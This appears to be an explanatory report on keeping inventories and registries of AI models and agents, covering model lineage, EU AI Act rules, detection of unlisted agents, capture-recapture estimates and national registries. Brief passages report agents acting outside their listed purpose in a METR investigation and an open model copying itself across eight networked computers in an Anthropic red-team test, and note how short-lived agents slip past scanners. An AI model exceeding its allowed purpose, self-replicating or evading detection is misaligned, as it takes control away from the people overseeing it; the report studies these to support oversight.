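A firm that records its fine-tunes also has to record what it made them from. On Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing AI models, developers often build on models that others have already modified. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) draws family trees from developers' descriptions of 1.86 million models there. One IBM model had 146 documented descendants over five generations. Five of its 18 direct children were fine-tunes and the rest were compressed copies, and only two of the 18 had children of their own.

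Descriptions often became less reliable with each generation of derived models. Laufer and colleagues found that model cards, the documents that explain what a model is for and how it performs, grew shorter and relied more on templates. Only 67% of the models had a card. Licenses tended to become more permissive, sometimes departing from the parent model's terms. If the insurer fine-tuned a great-grandchild of a restricted model, the nearest card might list permissions that the original owner never granted.

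The family trees include only links that developers declared. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) estimates how many links are missing. Its analysis of more than 800,000 models found that about 60% had no card or a card without useful information about their origins. Even the informative cards often named the original ancestor and not the immediate parent. From a manual check of 500 cards, the study estimates that fewer than 165,000 models had a card naming the parent, which is about one in five:

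165,000 ÷ 800,000 ≈ 0.21

Researchers can also look for evidence of descent in the models themselves. In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran an existing test that compares only the models' outputs on 160 pairs of derived models and their true ancestors, and on 2,400 pairs that didn't match. The test identified 146 of the 160 true pairs (91%) and wrongly flagged one of the 2,400 others.

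Such a test shows that two models are related but not which came first. Li and colleagues' own method establishes the order by bringing in a third model from the same family. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they can be treated as a position on a map with billions of dimensions. Suppose the parent sits at the origin and fine-tuning moves one child one step east and another one step north. From the parent, the two children lie in unrelated directions, at an angle of 90 degrees. From the eastern child, the parent lies to the west and the sibling to the northwest, only 45 degrees apart. The method measures this overlap with the cosine of the angle:

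cos 90° = 0, cos 45° ≈ 0.71

The model with the lower overlap is more likely to be the parent. Across 176 language models in 16 families, one version of the method correctly identified the parent in 95.3% of parent-child pairs.

The method needs the model's weights, which the vendor of the recruitment software is unlikely to give the insurer. Li and colleagues scored it against the family relationships that developers had declared on Hugging Face, so errors in those declarations would affect the score. The method also assumes that different fine-tunes move the weights in fairly different directions. The insurer trained all three of its fine-tunes on claims letters, so their directions may be similar. If two fine-tunes moved equally far and the cosine between their directions was above 0.5, the method would mistake the child for the parent. A data team can avoid the problem by recording the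 parent on the day it trains the model.

### When does a modified model become a new one?

The EU has had to answer a related question to decide who is legally responsible for a modified model. The AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data, among other duties. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the Act doesn't specify which changes make someone else the provider of a new model. The Commission filled this gap with guidelines in July 2025.

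Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning its potential for large-scale harm. The Commission's *General FAQ* gives an indicator of such a change: the modification uses more than one third of the compute (the number of calculations) used to train the original model. A company that passes this threshold has to document only its own changes and new training data. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers.

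A company that can't know or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model uses a fixed number instead. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, this is a third of 10²⁵ calculations if the original model is one with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ otherwise. The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act don't seem to have affected these rules, as none of the changes in Mayer Brown's summary concerns modified models.

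The insurer's fine-tunes fall far below the threshold. Suppose the supplier trained the original model on 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read, and the insurer's letters contain 50 million tokens, which it runs through the model three times. If each token takes the same amount of compute, the insurer's share is:

(50 million × 3) ÷ 15 trillion = 0.00001

It would need about 33,000 times as much training to reach the one-third threshold. The Commission intended the threshold to exempt most fine-tuning and expects few modifications to reach it for now.

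The compute threshold is therefore a poor rule for an internal inventory. A small amount of training can teach a model to refuse more claims from one neighborhood, and an overseer couldn't detect that from the amount of compute used. The Commission's rule identifies who must write documentation for regulators and for companies that build on a model. The insurer needs to know whether it can still rely on earlier tests, so it should create a new entry after any further training.

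The rule also treats suppliers and customers differently. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the one-third threshold applies only to outside modifiers. Further development by the original provider, before or after release, always counts as part of the same model. A supplier could therefore retrain its model extensively without legally creating a new one, and the insurer would have to keep its own record of versions and dates to know that the model had changed.

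### Linking the records

An organization doesn't have to settle on a single unit. It can keep short records of several kinds and link them, so that staff enter each fact once. Part of the insurer's inventory might look like this:

| Record | Facts it holds | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Base model A, version 3 | Supplier, license, release date | None |
| Fine-tune 2 | Training data, test results | Derived from base model A, version 3 |
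| Claims agent, version 7 | Instructions, tools, permissions, owner | Calls fine-tune 2 |
| Sorting claims | People affected, legal duties, risk class | Carried out by the claims agent |

The insurer would have 57 records for its two base models, three fine-tunes, 40 agents and 12 uses. In the same way, the IRS could have kept one record for its audit system and linked it to three uses, which would have met GAO's objection without repeating the technical description.

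The type of link between entries matters because it determines which entries a flaw or change affects. If someone finds a flaw in base model A, the insurer should check fine-tune 2, because it probably inherited the flaw. If the supplier replaces version 3 with version 4 on its own servers, fine-tune 2 doesn't change, but agents that call the supplier's model directly may suddenly behave differently.

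Software companies already keep lists of the components in each program, known as software bills of materials, which help them find every program that contains a faulty component. Quessadda-Vial (2026) argues in *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* that these lists mainly cover software packages, datasets and the steps that produced them. They don't represent the instructions, tools, policies and other agents that an agent's behavior also depends on.

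Quessadda-Vial, who works at the consultancy PwC, proposes giving each of these parts its own versioned record. Nobody edits a saved version, so any change produces a new one. An investigator could then reconstruct which instructions and permissions the claims agent had on the day it drafted a wrong refusal. When someone changes a part, software follows the links between records and marks everything that depends on that part as affected. Marking can only raise a record's level of concern, and there are only a few levels, so the process always ends and gives the same result whatever order the software follows.

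Quessadda-Vial built a working version in code and tested it on agents from three common development frameworks, where it kept the information that governance required. The trials used prepared configurations, so they don't show whether staff in a busy firm would keep the links up to date. Two records with a missing link between them can mislead more than a single long entry, because a search for everything that depends on base model A would miss the unlinked record and return a list that looks complete.

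### Events that should force an update

IRS policy requires staff to confirm or correct each entry at least once a year, and also whenever a change makes it inaccurate, such as a new purpose or a different status. An annual check is too slow for agents that staff can rebuild in an afternoon. The insurer would need to update a record when:

- a supplier changes, replaces or withdraws a model;
- the data team trains a model further or replaces its training data;
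- someone gives an agent a new tool, data source or permission, or rewrites its instructions;
- another department starts using a system, or staff start using it for a new purpose;
- the owner leaves or moves to another job;
- an error harms a customer, or a test fails;
- someone switches the system off.

Software can detect several of these events. The system that grants access to the claims database can block a new permission until the agent's record includes it, and the personnel system can flag that an owner has left. Changes in how people work are harder to detect. When the claims staff began approving refusals in batches of fifty, no file, permission or version number changed. Somebody has to visit the department to learn that human review has become a formality, and it would be useful to record the date of the last visit in its own field.

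### Where the comparison with chemicals breaks down

The chemical lists had trouble with units too, since one program counted the ammonia on a whole site and another counted it in a single process. But both could measure it by weight. More ammonia is generally more dangerous, so a threshold of 10,000 pounds is a rough but sensible way to decide who must report.

AI has no equivalent of weight, though training compute comes closest. The Commission uses it to decide which models count as general-purpose and which probably pose systemic risk. Compute can indicate what a model is capable of, but it doesn't change when a firm gives the model access to medical files. The number of runs isn't enough on its own either. If the claims agent handles 500 claims a day and gets 1% of them wrong, it harms five customers a day. An agent that sends 500 meeting reminders a day with the same error rate causes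 five missed meetings. A useful threshold would have to combine the number of people affected with the seriousness of an error, and someone would have to judge how serious an error is.

A chemical plant can also check its stock by arithmetic, because what it bought minus what it used or lost should equal what remains. Boeing's chromium error was a mistake in this kind of calculation. The calculation doesn't work for AI, because staff can download one model and copy it to 50 computers. The purchase records would show one model, or none if the download was free.

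Finally, ammonia in a tank doesn't change, but a supplier can change a model for all its customers on the same day. That could make thousands of accurate inventories outdated at once, though a single notice from the supplier could correct them all. The AI Act partly provides for such notice by requiring providers of general-purpose models to keep their documentation up to date and give it to companies that build the models into their own systems. For the insurer's recruitment software, that company is the vendor, so the insurer will learn of a change only if the vendor passes the notice on.

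## How can an organization find the AI systems that nobody listed?

The insurer can fill its inventory by asking staff what they use, by searching for the traces that AI systems leave, or by withholding keys, budget and data from a system until somebody has listed it. Each method misses systems that another would catch. The insurer can also compare the results of the first two methods to estimate how many systems it still hasn't found.

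### Asking staff

The head of IT can send every department a form, have one person in each collect the answers, and then look for answers that seem odd. If one claims office lists six AI agents and another of the same size lists none, somebody should phone the second office. Asking people also reveals facts that no machine records, such as whether anyone reads the refusal letters before approving them.

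Staff can't report AI that they don't recognize, so nobody in recruitment would mention AI features that a vendor switched on in an update. It helps to ask staff which software drafts, sorts or scores things, without using the term "AI". The question also has to reach every department. The Small Business Administration overlooked its fraud tool because it asked only within its technology office.

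Other people know what they use and keep quiet about it. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of 48,000 people around the world, in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it. The 61% figure shows that many people would give a false answer on the insurer's form. It doesn't show how many systems are missing from the list, because it includes people who passed off a summary from a listed chatbot as their own work. The insurer could promise not to punish anyone who reports a tool before a set date.

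### Searching for traces

A search relies less on people's honesty. It has five steps:

1. Draw up a list of AI products and the web addresses of AI services.
2. Look for them in records that the firm already keeps.
3. Trace each match to a person or department.
4. Discard the false alarms, which took up much of EPA's time when it compared its chemical lists.
5. Ask the owner to complete the entry, because a trace rarely reveals what a system is for.

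| Record | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts and invoices | Products the firm pays for, and who ordered them | Free tools; AI that the contract doesn't mention |
| Network traffic | AI services that staff reach from the firm's network | What they did there; models that run on a laptop |
| Installed software | AI products on the firm's computers | Short scripts that need no installation |
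| Accounts and access keys | Software that can log in to the firm's systems, and what it can reach | Agents that use an employee's own login |
| System logs | Models that the firm's applications call | Applications that send no logs |

Reading contracts needs no special technology, but the IRS had thousands of contract documents that it had not checked for AI.

The best official measurement of unapproved AI use comes from network traffic in Canada. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) found that 12,000 of the province's 55,000 public servants (22%) visited about 400 AI-related websites between April and August 2025. The government had approved only one website for generative AI, Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which accounted for about 6% of staff's use of such sites. The other 94% was on popular sites it had not approved.

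The security tool behind these figures recorded which sites staff visited and how much data they sent, but not what they typed or uploaded. Some of the visits had nothing to do with work. The audit shows that unapproved use was common, but not how many public services relied on it. It also leaves out anything staff did on their own phones.

The ministry in charge already had the list of sites, and its tool had given 244 of them a security score of five or less out of ten, but the ministry had left many of them unblocked. When the federal government and British Columbia blocked one AI site in February 2025, Ontario warned its staff about the site that month but didn't block it until March. The ministry's list was reasonably complete for web use, but it led to little action.

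No official or academic body seems to have made a similar count of unlisted agents or agents without an owner. Most available figures come from companies that sell discovery tools. One such company, cited by Canale and Soulis, estimates that security teams see about a third of the AI in their organizations. It studied its own customers, who may have bought the tool because they suspected a problem.

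### Looking inside the laptop

Network records show a connection to an AI service but not the program that opened it. If a clerk writes a script that calls the same supplier's model as the approved claims agent, the two can look identical in these records. An agent that uses a model stored on the clerk's laptop makes no connection to an outside AI service. A list of installed products can miss these agents too, because a working agent can be a few dozen lines of text that need no installation.

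Canale and Soulis show why the alternative of looking for programs that behave like agents, by staying connected to an outside service and running commands on the computer, doesn't work well. Replacing the address of an agent's model with the address of an ordinary online service produces a normal automation script that behaves in exactly the same way, so a rule based only on behavior has to flag both programs or neither. They tested two simple rules of this kind on nine harmless programs, and each rule flagged four, including a routine installation of a software package.

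Their own tool, Agent Detector, also checks which service a program connects to. It has a catalog of 39 AI tools and 184 address entries for AI services. It combines a match with other evidence, such as settings files and the commands a program has started. In the main test, it flagged none of the nine harmless programs and found each of the 12 test agents in at least three of five runs.

That test was close to a best case because Canale and Soulis built the agents themselves, ran everything on one workstation and scanned seconds after each agent started. They have proposed a trial in a working organization but haven't run one.

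Agents that run briefly are much harder to detect. The tool missed an agent that ran for five seconds and finished before the scan. Another agent contacted its model every ten seconds and closed the connection after five. Canale and Soulis scanned for it 40 times at random intervals and found it 15 times (38%). For many AI services, the tool also depends on the computer's temporary record of recently visited addresses, which lasts only one to five minutes, so an hourly scan will usually miss an agent that has kept the same connection open for an hour.

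Repeated scans help with an agent that comes back. Suppose a script runs for 30 seconds every working day, and the scanner looks once an hour at a random moment. The chance of catching it on any one day is 30 in 3,600, or 0.8%. Over 250 working days, the chance of catching it at least once is:

1 − (1 − 30/3,600)²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.88

But if the script always starts at 9:00 and the scan always runs at 9:30, the scan will never find it. Canale and Soulis ran into this problem when their scans and their intermittent agent both ran on regular schedules, and the result depended on how the schedules lined up. Software that records every new program and connection would avoid the problem but would require much closer monitoring.

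### How many systems are on neither list?

Suppose the insurer's inventory now has 120 systems. A separate search of the logs finds 90, of which 60 are also in the inventory. The search found 60 of the 120 listed systems, which is half. If it also found half of the unlisted ones, then its 90 systems are half of everything, and the total is 180:

120 × 90 ÷ 60 = 180

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by tagging some, putting them back and seeing what share of the next catch has tags. The estimate for the insurer divides up like this:

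| | Search found it | Search missed it |
|---|---|---|
| In the inventory | 60 | 60 |
| Not in the inventory | 30 | 30 (estimated) |

The bottom right number is the product of the two numbers for systems on only one list, divided by the number on both: 60 × 30 ÷ 60 = 30. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* uses this formula to estimate how many deaths neither officials nor churches recorded. About 30 of the insurer's systems are on neither list, so its inventory is about 67% complete (120 ÷ 180). Chance alone makes the total of 180 uncertain by about 18 in either direction.

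The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that the search is equally likely to find a system whether or not it is in the inventory. This is often false. *Legionnaires’ disease*, a study of how completely doctors and laboratories in Belgium reported the illness, compared two lists of cases, but the microbiologists who supplied the second list were also legally required to report their cases to the authorities. A case they noticed was therefore likely to be on both lists. This dependence makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small, so the register looks more complete than it is.

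An AI inventory has the same problem because some systems are easier to notice than others. A product that 300 people use every day will turn up in the survey and in the logs, while an agent that one person built may turn up in neither. Imagine that the insurer really has 250 systems, of which 100 are well known and 150 obscure:

| | Total | In the inventory | Found by the search | On both lists | On neither |
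|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 100 | 90 | 60 | 54 | 4 |
| Obscure | 150 | 30 | 30 | 6 | 96 |
| All | 250 | 120 | 90 | 60 | 100 |

The insurer would see the same 120, 90 and 60 as before and calculate 180 again. In fact the inventory is 48% complete, and 100 systems are on neither list. The lists are independent within each group, since the search found 60% of the well-known systems and 20% of the obscure ones whether or not they were in the inventory. The error comes entirely from mixing the groups. If the insurer could tell them apart, it could make a separate estimate for each and get the right answer:

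90 × 60 ÷ 54 = 100 and 30 × 30 ÷ 6 = 150

Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If the inventory calls an agent "claims helper" and the log shows only the code of its access key, staff may not realize that both entries refer to the same system. Missing ten of the 60 matches would raise the estimate from 180 to 216. The estimate would also be too high if the log search concentrated on departments that had ignored the survey, because the overlap would be unusually small.

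With only two lists, the insurer can't tell how far they depend on each other. According to *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a study of deaths at work in Norway, nobody can test the assumptions behind this kind of estimate directly. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* therefore recommends using at least three lists. The insurer could use expense claims as its third. Suppose 50 AI systems appear in expense claims, and the inventory has 30 of them and the log search found 20. If the inventory and the log search were independent, about 12 of the 50 would be on both (30 × 20 ÷ 50). If 18 are on both, the two lists tend to catch the same systems, and the estimate of 180 is probably too low.

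Another remedy is to merge lists that depend heavily on each other. The researchers in Bohol merged two sets of official death records before comparing them with church records. If the purchasing office writes both the insurer's invoices and its list of approved products, the insurer should merge those two lists.

No company or auditor seems to have published an estimate of this kind for an AI inventory. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies the method to individual actions by AI agents and sets six conditions for using it on incomplete logs. Even a careful estimate covers only systems that had some chance of appearing on each list. If staff would never report the AI tools on their own phones and the log search can't detect them, the figure of 180 doesn't include those tools.

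### No entry, no key

The insurer could instead require an entry before it grants access. Suppose someone in marketing wants an agent to read the customer mailbox. They fill in the entry, and a manager confirms the owner and purpose. The access system then issues a key that opens only that mailbox and expires after 90 days unless the owner renews it. When someone marks the agent as retired, the key stops working.

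People who want a system to work now have a reason to list it, just as banks that want to use a model to lower their capital requirement must first tell their supervisor about it. The rule can also uncover old agents. The insurer could announce that every existing key will lapse in three months unless somebody claims it. The unclaimed keys would then form a list of software without an owner. Staff should check what each piece of software does before switching it off, because one may run the monthly payments.

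*Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) describes a registry, built on Amazon's cloud platform, for agents that pass work to one another. An agent that needs help searches the registry and finds only agents that staff have marked as published, not drafts or withdrawn agents. However, an agent that already has a withdrawn agent's address might still call it unless its key has also lapsed.

*Who Governs the Machine?* proposes giving an agent access for one task and removing it when the task ends. The paper reports that software has more than 80 accounts and keys for each one that belongs to a person. At that ratio, an insurer with 800 staff, each with one account, would have more than 64,000 of them. Most would belong to ordinary programs, so a list of them would not show which ones belong to agents.

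Keys that expire would also limit how fast unapproved tools pile up. Canale and Soulis point out that an agent can write scripts and set up further agents, which may do the same. In their illustration, each employee who uses agents makes one new tool every two months, and existing tools produce new ones equal to 10% of the stock each month. If the firm finds and retires 15% of the stock each month, the number levels off at ten tools per employee:

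0.5 ÷ (0.15 − 0.10) = 10

If it retires only 5%, the stock grows without limit. The numbers are invented, and Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of how often agents create other agents. Real growth would also slow as people ran out of useful things to build. The calculation still shows why one thorough search isn't enough.

A rule about keys misses any AI use that doesn't need a key. An employee can paste a claim file into a free chatbot, and an agent on a laptop can act with its user's own login. A department can also register one agent and let nine others use its key, or write a vague purpose to get through the form. Even an agent with an accurate entry can act outside its listed purpose. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found this with agents that OpenAI had launched for a known test.

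Sources disagree about how strictly to enforce such a rule. Ontario's auditors recommended blocking unsafe AI websites, while Canale and Soulis argue that a firm that blocks what it can't see drives people to personal devices and loses even its partial view of AI use. Their tool instead asks users to acknowledge a notice about the firm's policy. Both positions can be right. Ontario could already see which sites its staff visited, so it had little to lose by blocking the worst of them. The insurer doesn't yet know what its staff have built, so it would learn more by first asking them to register their agents, with approval that takes a day rather than a month.

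### Registries that fill themselves

Several designs would have software write the registry entries. Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues (2026) built the most ambitious one, described in *AI Trust OS*, to replace forms with evidence from machines. It connects to a firm's cloud accounts with read-only keys and also reads the services where developers log their applications' calls to models. When it finds a model in use that is missing from the registry, it adds an entry.

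In April 2026, Bandara and colleagues ran the system on what they call a representative workspace. It found four active models, including an unregistered fine-tune in daily use with no recorded owner, risk class or training history. The workspace belonged to "Acme Financial Services", and Acme is a common name for made-up companies, so the firm may not be real. Finding one unregistered model out of four also doesn't show how many a typical firm misses.

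*Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that logs what an application does once its developers have added a few lines of code. Compliance officers still enroll each agent by hand and enter its purpose and risk. The paper demonstrates the platform only on an illustrative loan-approval assistant, and the company behind the platform employs most of the team.

Tools like these are better at keeping known entries current than at finding unlisted AI systems. They can show that an application has switched to another model, which people often forget to report. But developers have to connect an application before its logs are useful, and a clerk who builds an agent in an afternoon won't connect it.

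*Signals in the Noise* (2026) explains that an agent run by a company leaves traces both with the model's supplier, which logs each call, and in the company's own systems, which log what the agent did. Some suppliers let business customers switch off the logging of inputs and outputs. An insurer that did this to protect medical files would lose some of the evidence it needs to identify an agent, though the supplier's bill should still show which account used the model.

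No published test seems to show how many unlisted systems any of these designs would find in a working organization.

### Phones, vendors and the privacy of staff

None of these searches would find the AI in the insurer's recruitment software. The vendor's computers call the model, so nothing shows up on the insurer's network or laptops. The insurer has to ask the vendor, preferably under a contract that also requires notice of new AI features, and someone has to read the update notes. AI on employees' own phones is even harder to find. Canale and Soulis leave personal devices out of their design, and scanning them would intrude on employees' private lives. An employer can ask employees what they use, offer them an approved tool that is good enough to use, and restrict which files they can open on a personal device.

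Searching the firm's own laptops also raises privacy problems. A scan that runs every hour and identifies the user builds a timeline of when each person works with an agent, even if it never reads what they write. Under the GDPR, the employer must have a legal basis for this, collect no more data than it needs and tell staff about it. Canale and Soulis think a firm should also assume it must assess the effect on employees' rights before it starts. The employer can't simply rely on consent, because employees are rarely free to refuse.

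French law on monitoring employees is stricter than that of many other countries. An employer may not use a device to collect personal information about employees without telling them about it first, and one with at least 50 staff must consult the works council before it introduces a means of monitoring them. The French data protection authority generally considers permanent surveillance excessive. Some commercial products work without notifying users. Microsoft, for example, says in its guidance that users "are not notified or affected" when it scans managed computers, so a French firm would have to inform its staff separately.

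Logs can expose customers as well as staff. When Bandara and colleagues searched 2,847 log records, they found 43 email addresses, 112 patterns that looked like full names and seven that looked like Australian tax numbers, all in readable form. A firm that gathers such logs in one place to find its AI systems creates another store of personal data to protect. Canale and Soulis reduce the risk by recording which tools are present but no prompts, files or passwords. An investigator would know from such a record that a clerk's laptop runs an agent, but would have to ask the clerk what the agent does with the claims.

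## What would a government registry of companies' AI add?

The insurer can search its own laptops and question its own staff. Officials can do neither without legal powers, and no government has enough inspectors to visit every company that uses AI. A registry would instead make companies report their AI to the government. Some proposals cover only the few companies that train the largest models, while others would extend registration to AI agents, including those of ordinary firms.

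### The case for registering the largest models

In July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, officials knew only what developers chose to disclose about the most advanced models. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly (2023), in *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, pointed out that developers could only guess what their competitors were building. They proposed that anyone building a model at least slightly more capable than GPT-4 should confidentially tell a secure government office its size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. The developer would keep the model and the data. Using an unregistered model above the threshold would be illegal, so customers would ask developers for proof of registration.

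They also argued that the requirement would separate scrupulous developers from the rest. A company that refuses to file a short, confidential form gives investigators a reason to look at it. This argument is weaker for chemical warehouses, because many that failed to report probably didn't know the rule, but a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a model is unlikely to have overlooked its legal duties.

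A registry of this kind would also be short, because only a handful of developers can train the largest models. By comparison, about 460,000 US sites file chemical reports every year. One small office could read every entry, phone every developer and notice when a known company hadn't filed. If a model turned out to help people attack power grids, officials would know whom to call right away.

### What developers would report, and when

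McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, worked out the details. Hadfield is a co-author, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on the paper, so it doesn't provide independent support for the idea. It suggests that a developer should register a model that meets any one of these conditions:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations.
- Its training data contained at least 10¹⁴ tokens.
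- It uses at least 10¹² parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, at a time.
- Its training took at least 10²³ calculations, and it either learned mainly from data on a dangerous subject or has shown dangerous abilities, for example in biological weapons, cyberattacks or copying itself.

McKernon and colleagues chose these numbers to exclude every model released before 2024. Each entry would list the developer's legal identity and emergency contact, the model's size and compute, where its data came from, its test results, how the developer protects it from theft, and whether outsiders can download it. Developers would confirm or correct their entries twice a year.

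McKernon and colleagues propose that companies register a model before giving the public access to it. They chose this point because an earlier entry would lack test results and many models are never released. They accept that a model can do harm before release, for instance if it escapes control during testing or someone steals it, and that US drug companies must register a new drug before clinical trials begin.

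Registering every version of a model separately would be tedious. GPT-3, for example, began as eight models and grew to at least fifty. The proposal therefore groups versions into families. A developer would file a full entry for a new version only if it exceeded the most capable one in its family by, say, 20% in size, compute, data or a dangerous ability. Otherwise the developer would report only the new version's name.

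This rule has a gap if officials compare each version with the one before it. A developer could release five versions in a row, each with 15% more compute than the last, and double the compute without filing a full entry:

1.15⁵ ≈ 2.01

Comparing each version with the last full entry would close the gap, because the second release would then exceed 20%. The proposal also starts a new family after two years, which limits how much a series of small steps can add up to.

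McKernon and colleagues propose fining developers a share of their turnover for failing to register models, but they expect pressure from customers to be more effective. Customers could look up a model in a public search tool and would face fines for using an unregistered one in their business. A developer that can't sell an unregistered model has a strong reason to register it, just as banks have a strong reason to file their capital models. But fining customers gives a developer no reason to register a model it never sells.

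### Registering agents

None of the insurer's 40 agents would meet those thresholds. *Law at the Speed of AI*, by Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), reviews proposals to register agents directly. One, by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach, has three tiers modeled on company law. Basic registration would give an agent an identifier. Standard registration would record its function, the company responsible for it, the data it can reach and how independently it acts. In return, the company would get some legal protection, which would give it a reason to register even if registration were voluntary. Full registration would add a bond, which is money set aside to pay for harm, and a procedure for settling disputes.

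Blycha and colleagues propose their own system, in which an entry ties each agent to a legally responsible person or company and to a record of what it may do. Other companies' systems would check the entry before dealing with the agent. If a repair firm's agent asked the insurer for payment, the insurer's system would confirm who owned the agent and whether it was allowed to send bills, and would refuse an agent without an entry. Like vehicle registration, the system would identify who is responsible for an accident but wouldn't prevent it.

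A registry's protection depends on how many companies join, and some agents may have no owner. Blycha and colleagues describe a simplified test in which Anthropic's Frontier Red Team made the break-in step trivially easy, and an openly available model copied itself to all eight computers on a network in four of five trials. A registry wouldn't stop such copying but would make it harder for an unregistered copy to buy computing power or sell its work. Blycha and colleagues list testing their design in practice as an open question, and one company, Nooriam, currently controls the protocols the design relies on. Estonia is testing identity codes for AI agents.

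A registry of agents would be far too long to read. If 10,000 companies each had a tenth of the 18,000 agents found at the Fortune 500 company, it would have 18 million entries. Officials would need 300,000 hours to spend one minute on each. They could still search the registry to identify a particular agent, as people search license plate records to identify a vehicle. But it wouldn't help a regulator decide which company to inspect unless software could pick out the risky entries.

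### The EU's database

The EU's AI Act requires registration of AI systems for uses it lists as high-risk, such as hiring, education and law enforcement. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must enter itself and the system in an EU database before selling the system or putting it to use. Convergence Analysis (2024), a research group that also worked on the model registry proposal, described the database as fairly lightweight and seemingly intended mainly as a contact directory.

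The registry would contain little about the insurer. The vendor of its recruitment software would file one entry for the product, however many firms used it, and the insurer would not have to register as a user because only public bodies do. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes setting prices for life and health insurance but not handling claims, so the claims agent would probably have no entry. If the insurer built its own tool to rank job applicants, it would become the provider and have to register. Blycha and colleagues think agents outside the Act's list are "probably the majority".

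A provider can also decide that its system isn't high-risk even though its use is on the list, for example because it only prepares material for a person to assess. The original Act made the provider register such a system anyway. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping that duty, calling it a "disproportionate compliance burden" (Fernández Hernández, 2025, *Modificacion del RIA*). Providers would still have had to write down their reasoning and show it to authorities on request. *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, reports that the EU's data protection bodies objected that the change would undermine accountability and public trust.

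Parliament and the Council restored the registration duty, as *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), calls registration of these systems crucial for supervision but removes two fields from the form, the short summary of why the provider considers the system not to be high-risk and the list of countries where it is available. The provider still has to state the system's intended purpose and which legal exemption it relies on.

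Having an entry for a system matters more than the fields missing from it, because an authority can't ask for a company's reasoning about a system it has never heard of. In the United States, outsiders could count the 110 uses that agencies had presumed high-impact and then cleared, but only because the inventory listed them. Without the summary, though, readers will find it harder to tell a careful exemption from a careless one. Officials will have to request the full reasoning, and nobody yet knows how often they will.

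The amendments delayed the controls on high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They didn't move the duty to register, which is in a separate article and originally applied from 2 August 2026. A press report quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* noted this mismatch but also said that registration appeared to have moved to the second half of 2027. Since the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply until December 2027, an authority would struggle to penalize a company for not registering one before then. There seems to be no published count of registry entries.

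Even after that date, the database will omit many older systems. The Act covers high-risk systems already on the market by then only if their design changes significantly afterward, though providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A vendor that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design might never have to register it.

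The database includes some systems before release. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company that tests a high-risk system under real conditions, outside an official test program, must register the test and submit a plan to the national authority. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the company can usually go ahead. Tests can last six months and be extended once for the same length of time, and authorities can inspect them without warning. Entries for tests in policing and border control go into a section closed to the public.

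Under the AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ training calculations. The Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk. But according to a recital, the duties don't apply to a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

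### China's filing system

China's filing system, announced in 2021, has some of the clearest evidence of use. According to Convergence Analysis, companies whose algorithms can influence public opinion or mobilize people must file them within ten days of publishing them. The filing includes the provider's name, the algorithm's field of use and a self-assessment. China later extended the requirement to software that generates images, voices and video, and then to services such as chatbots.

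The Cyberspace Administration of China, which runs the country's filing system, reported that 302 generative AI services had completed their filing by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. Developers have to test these services as well as list them. Under a 2024 standard from China's cybersecurity standards committee, they should draw at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them.

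In April 2025 the agency began a campaign against the misuse of AI, and its first targets included products that generated content for the public without having filed. By June the agency said it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products. That total also included other kinds of products, such as apps that create fake nude images, and the agency didn't say how many had failed to file. Still, officials were using the duty to file as a ground for removing products, and there is almost no sign of similar enforcement in the evidence on European data-processing records.

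Much of the testing concerns political content, so the system's success doesn't show that officials would notice a model that could help someone build a weapon. The rules for generative AI also exempt companies that develop or use it without offering it to the public in China.

### American reports on the largest models

President Biden's 2023 order on AI based its reporting requirements on training rather than release. A company had to tell the government about any current or planned training that would take more than 10²⁶ calculations, who held the finished models, how the company protected them, and what its safety tests had found. No model had passed that threshold when the order was issued. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports that would also cover the following six months. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finalized the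 rule.

The order also required reports on any computing cluster that could perform 10²⁰ calculations per second. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster could train a model at the threshold in about 12 days:

10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 1,000,000 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

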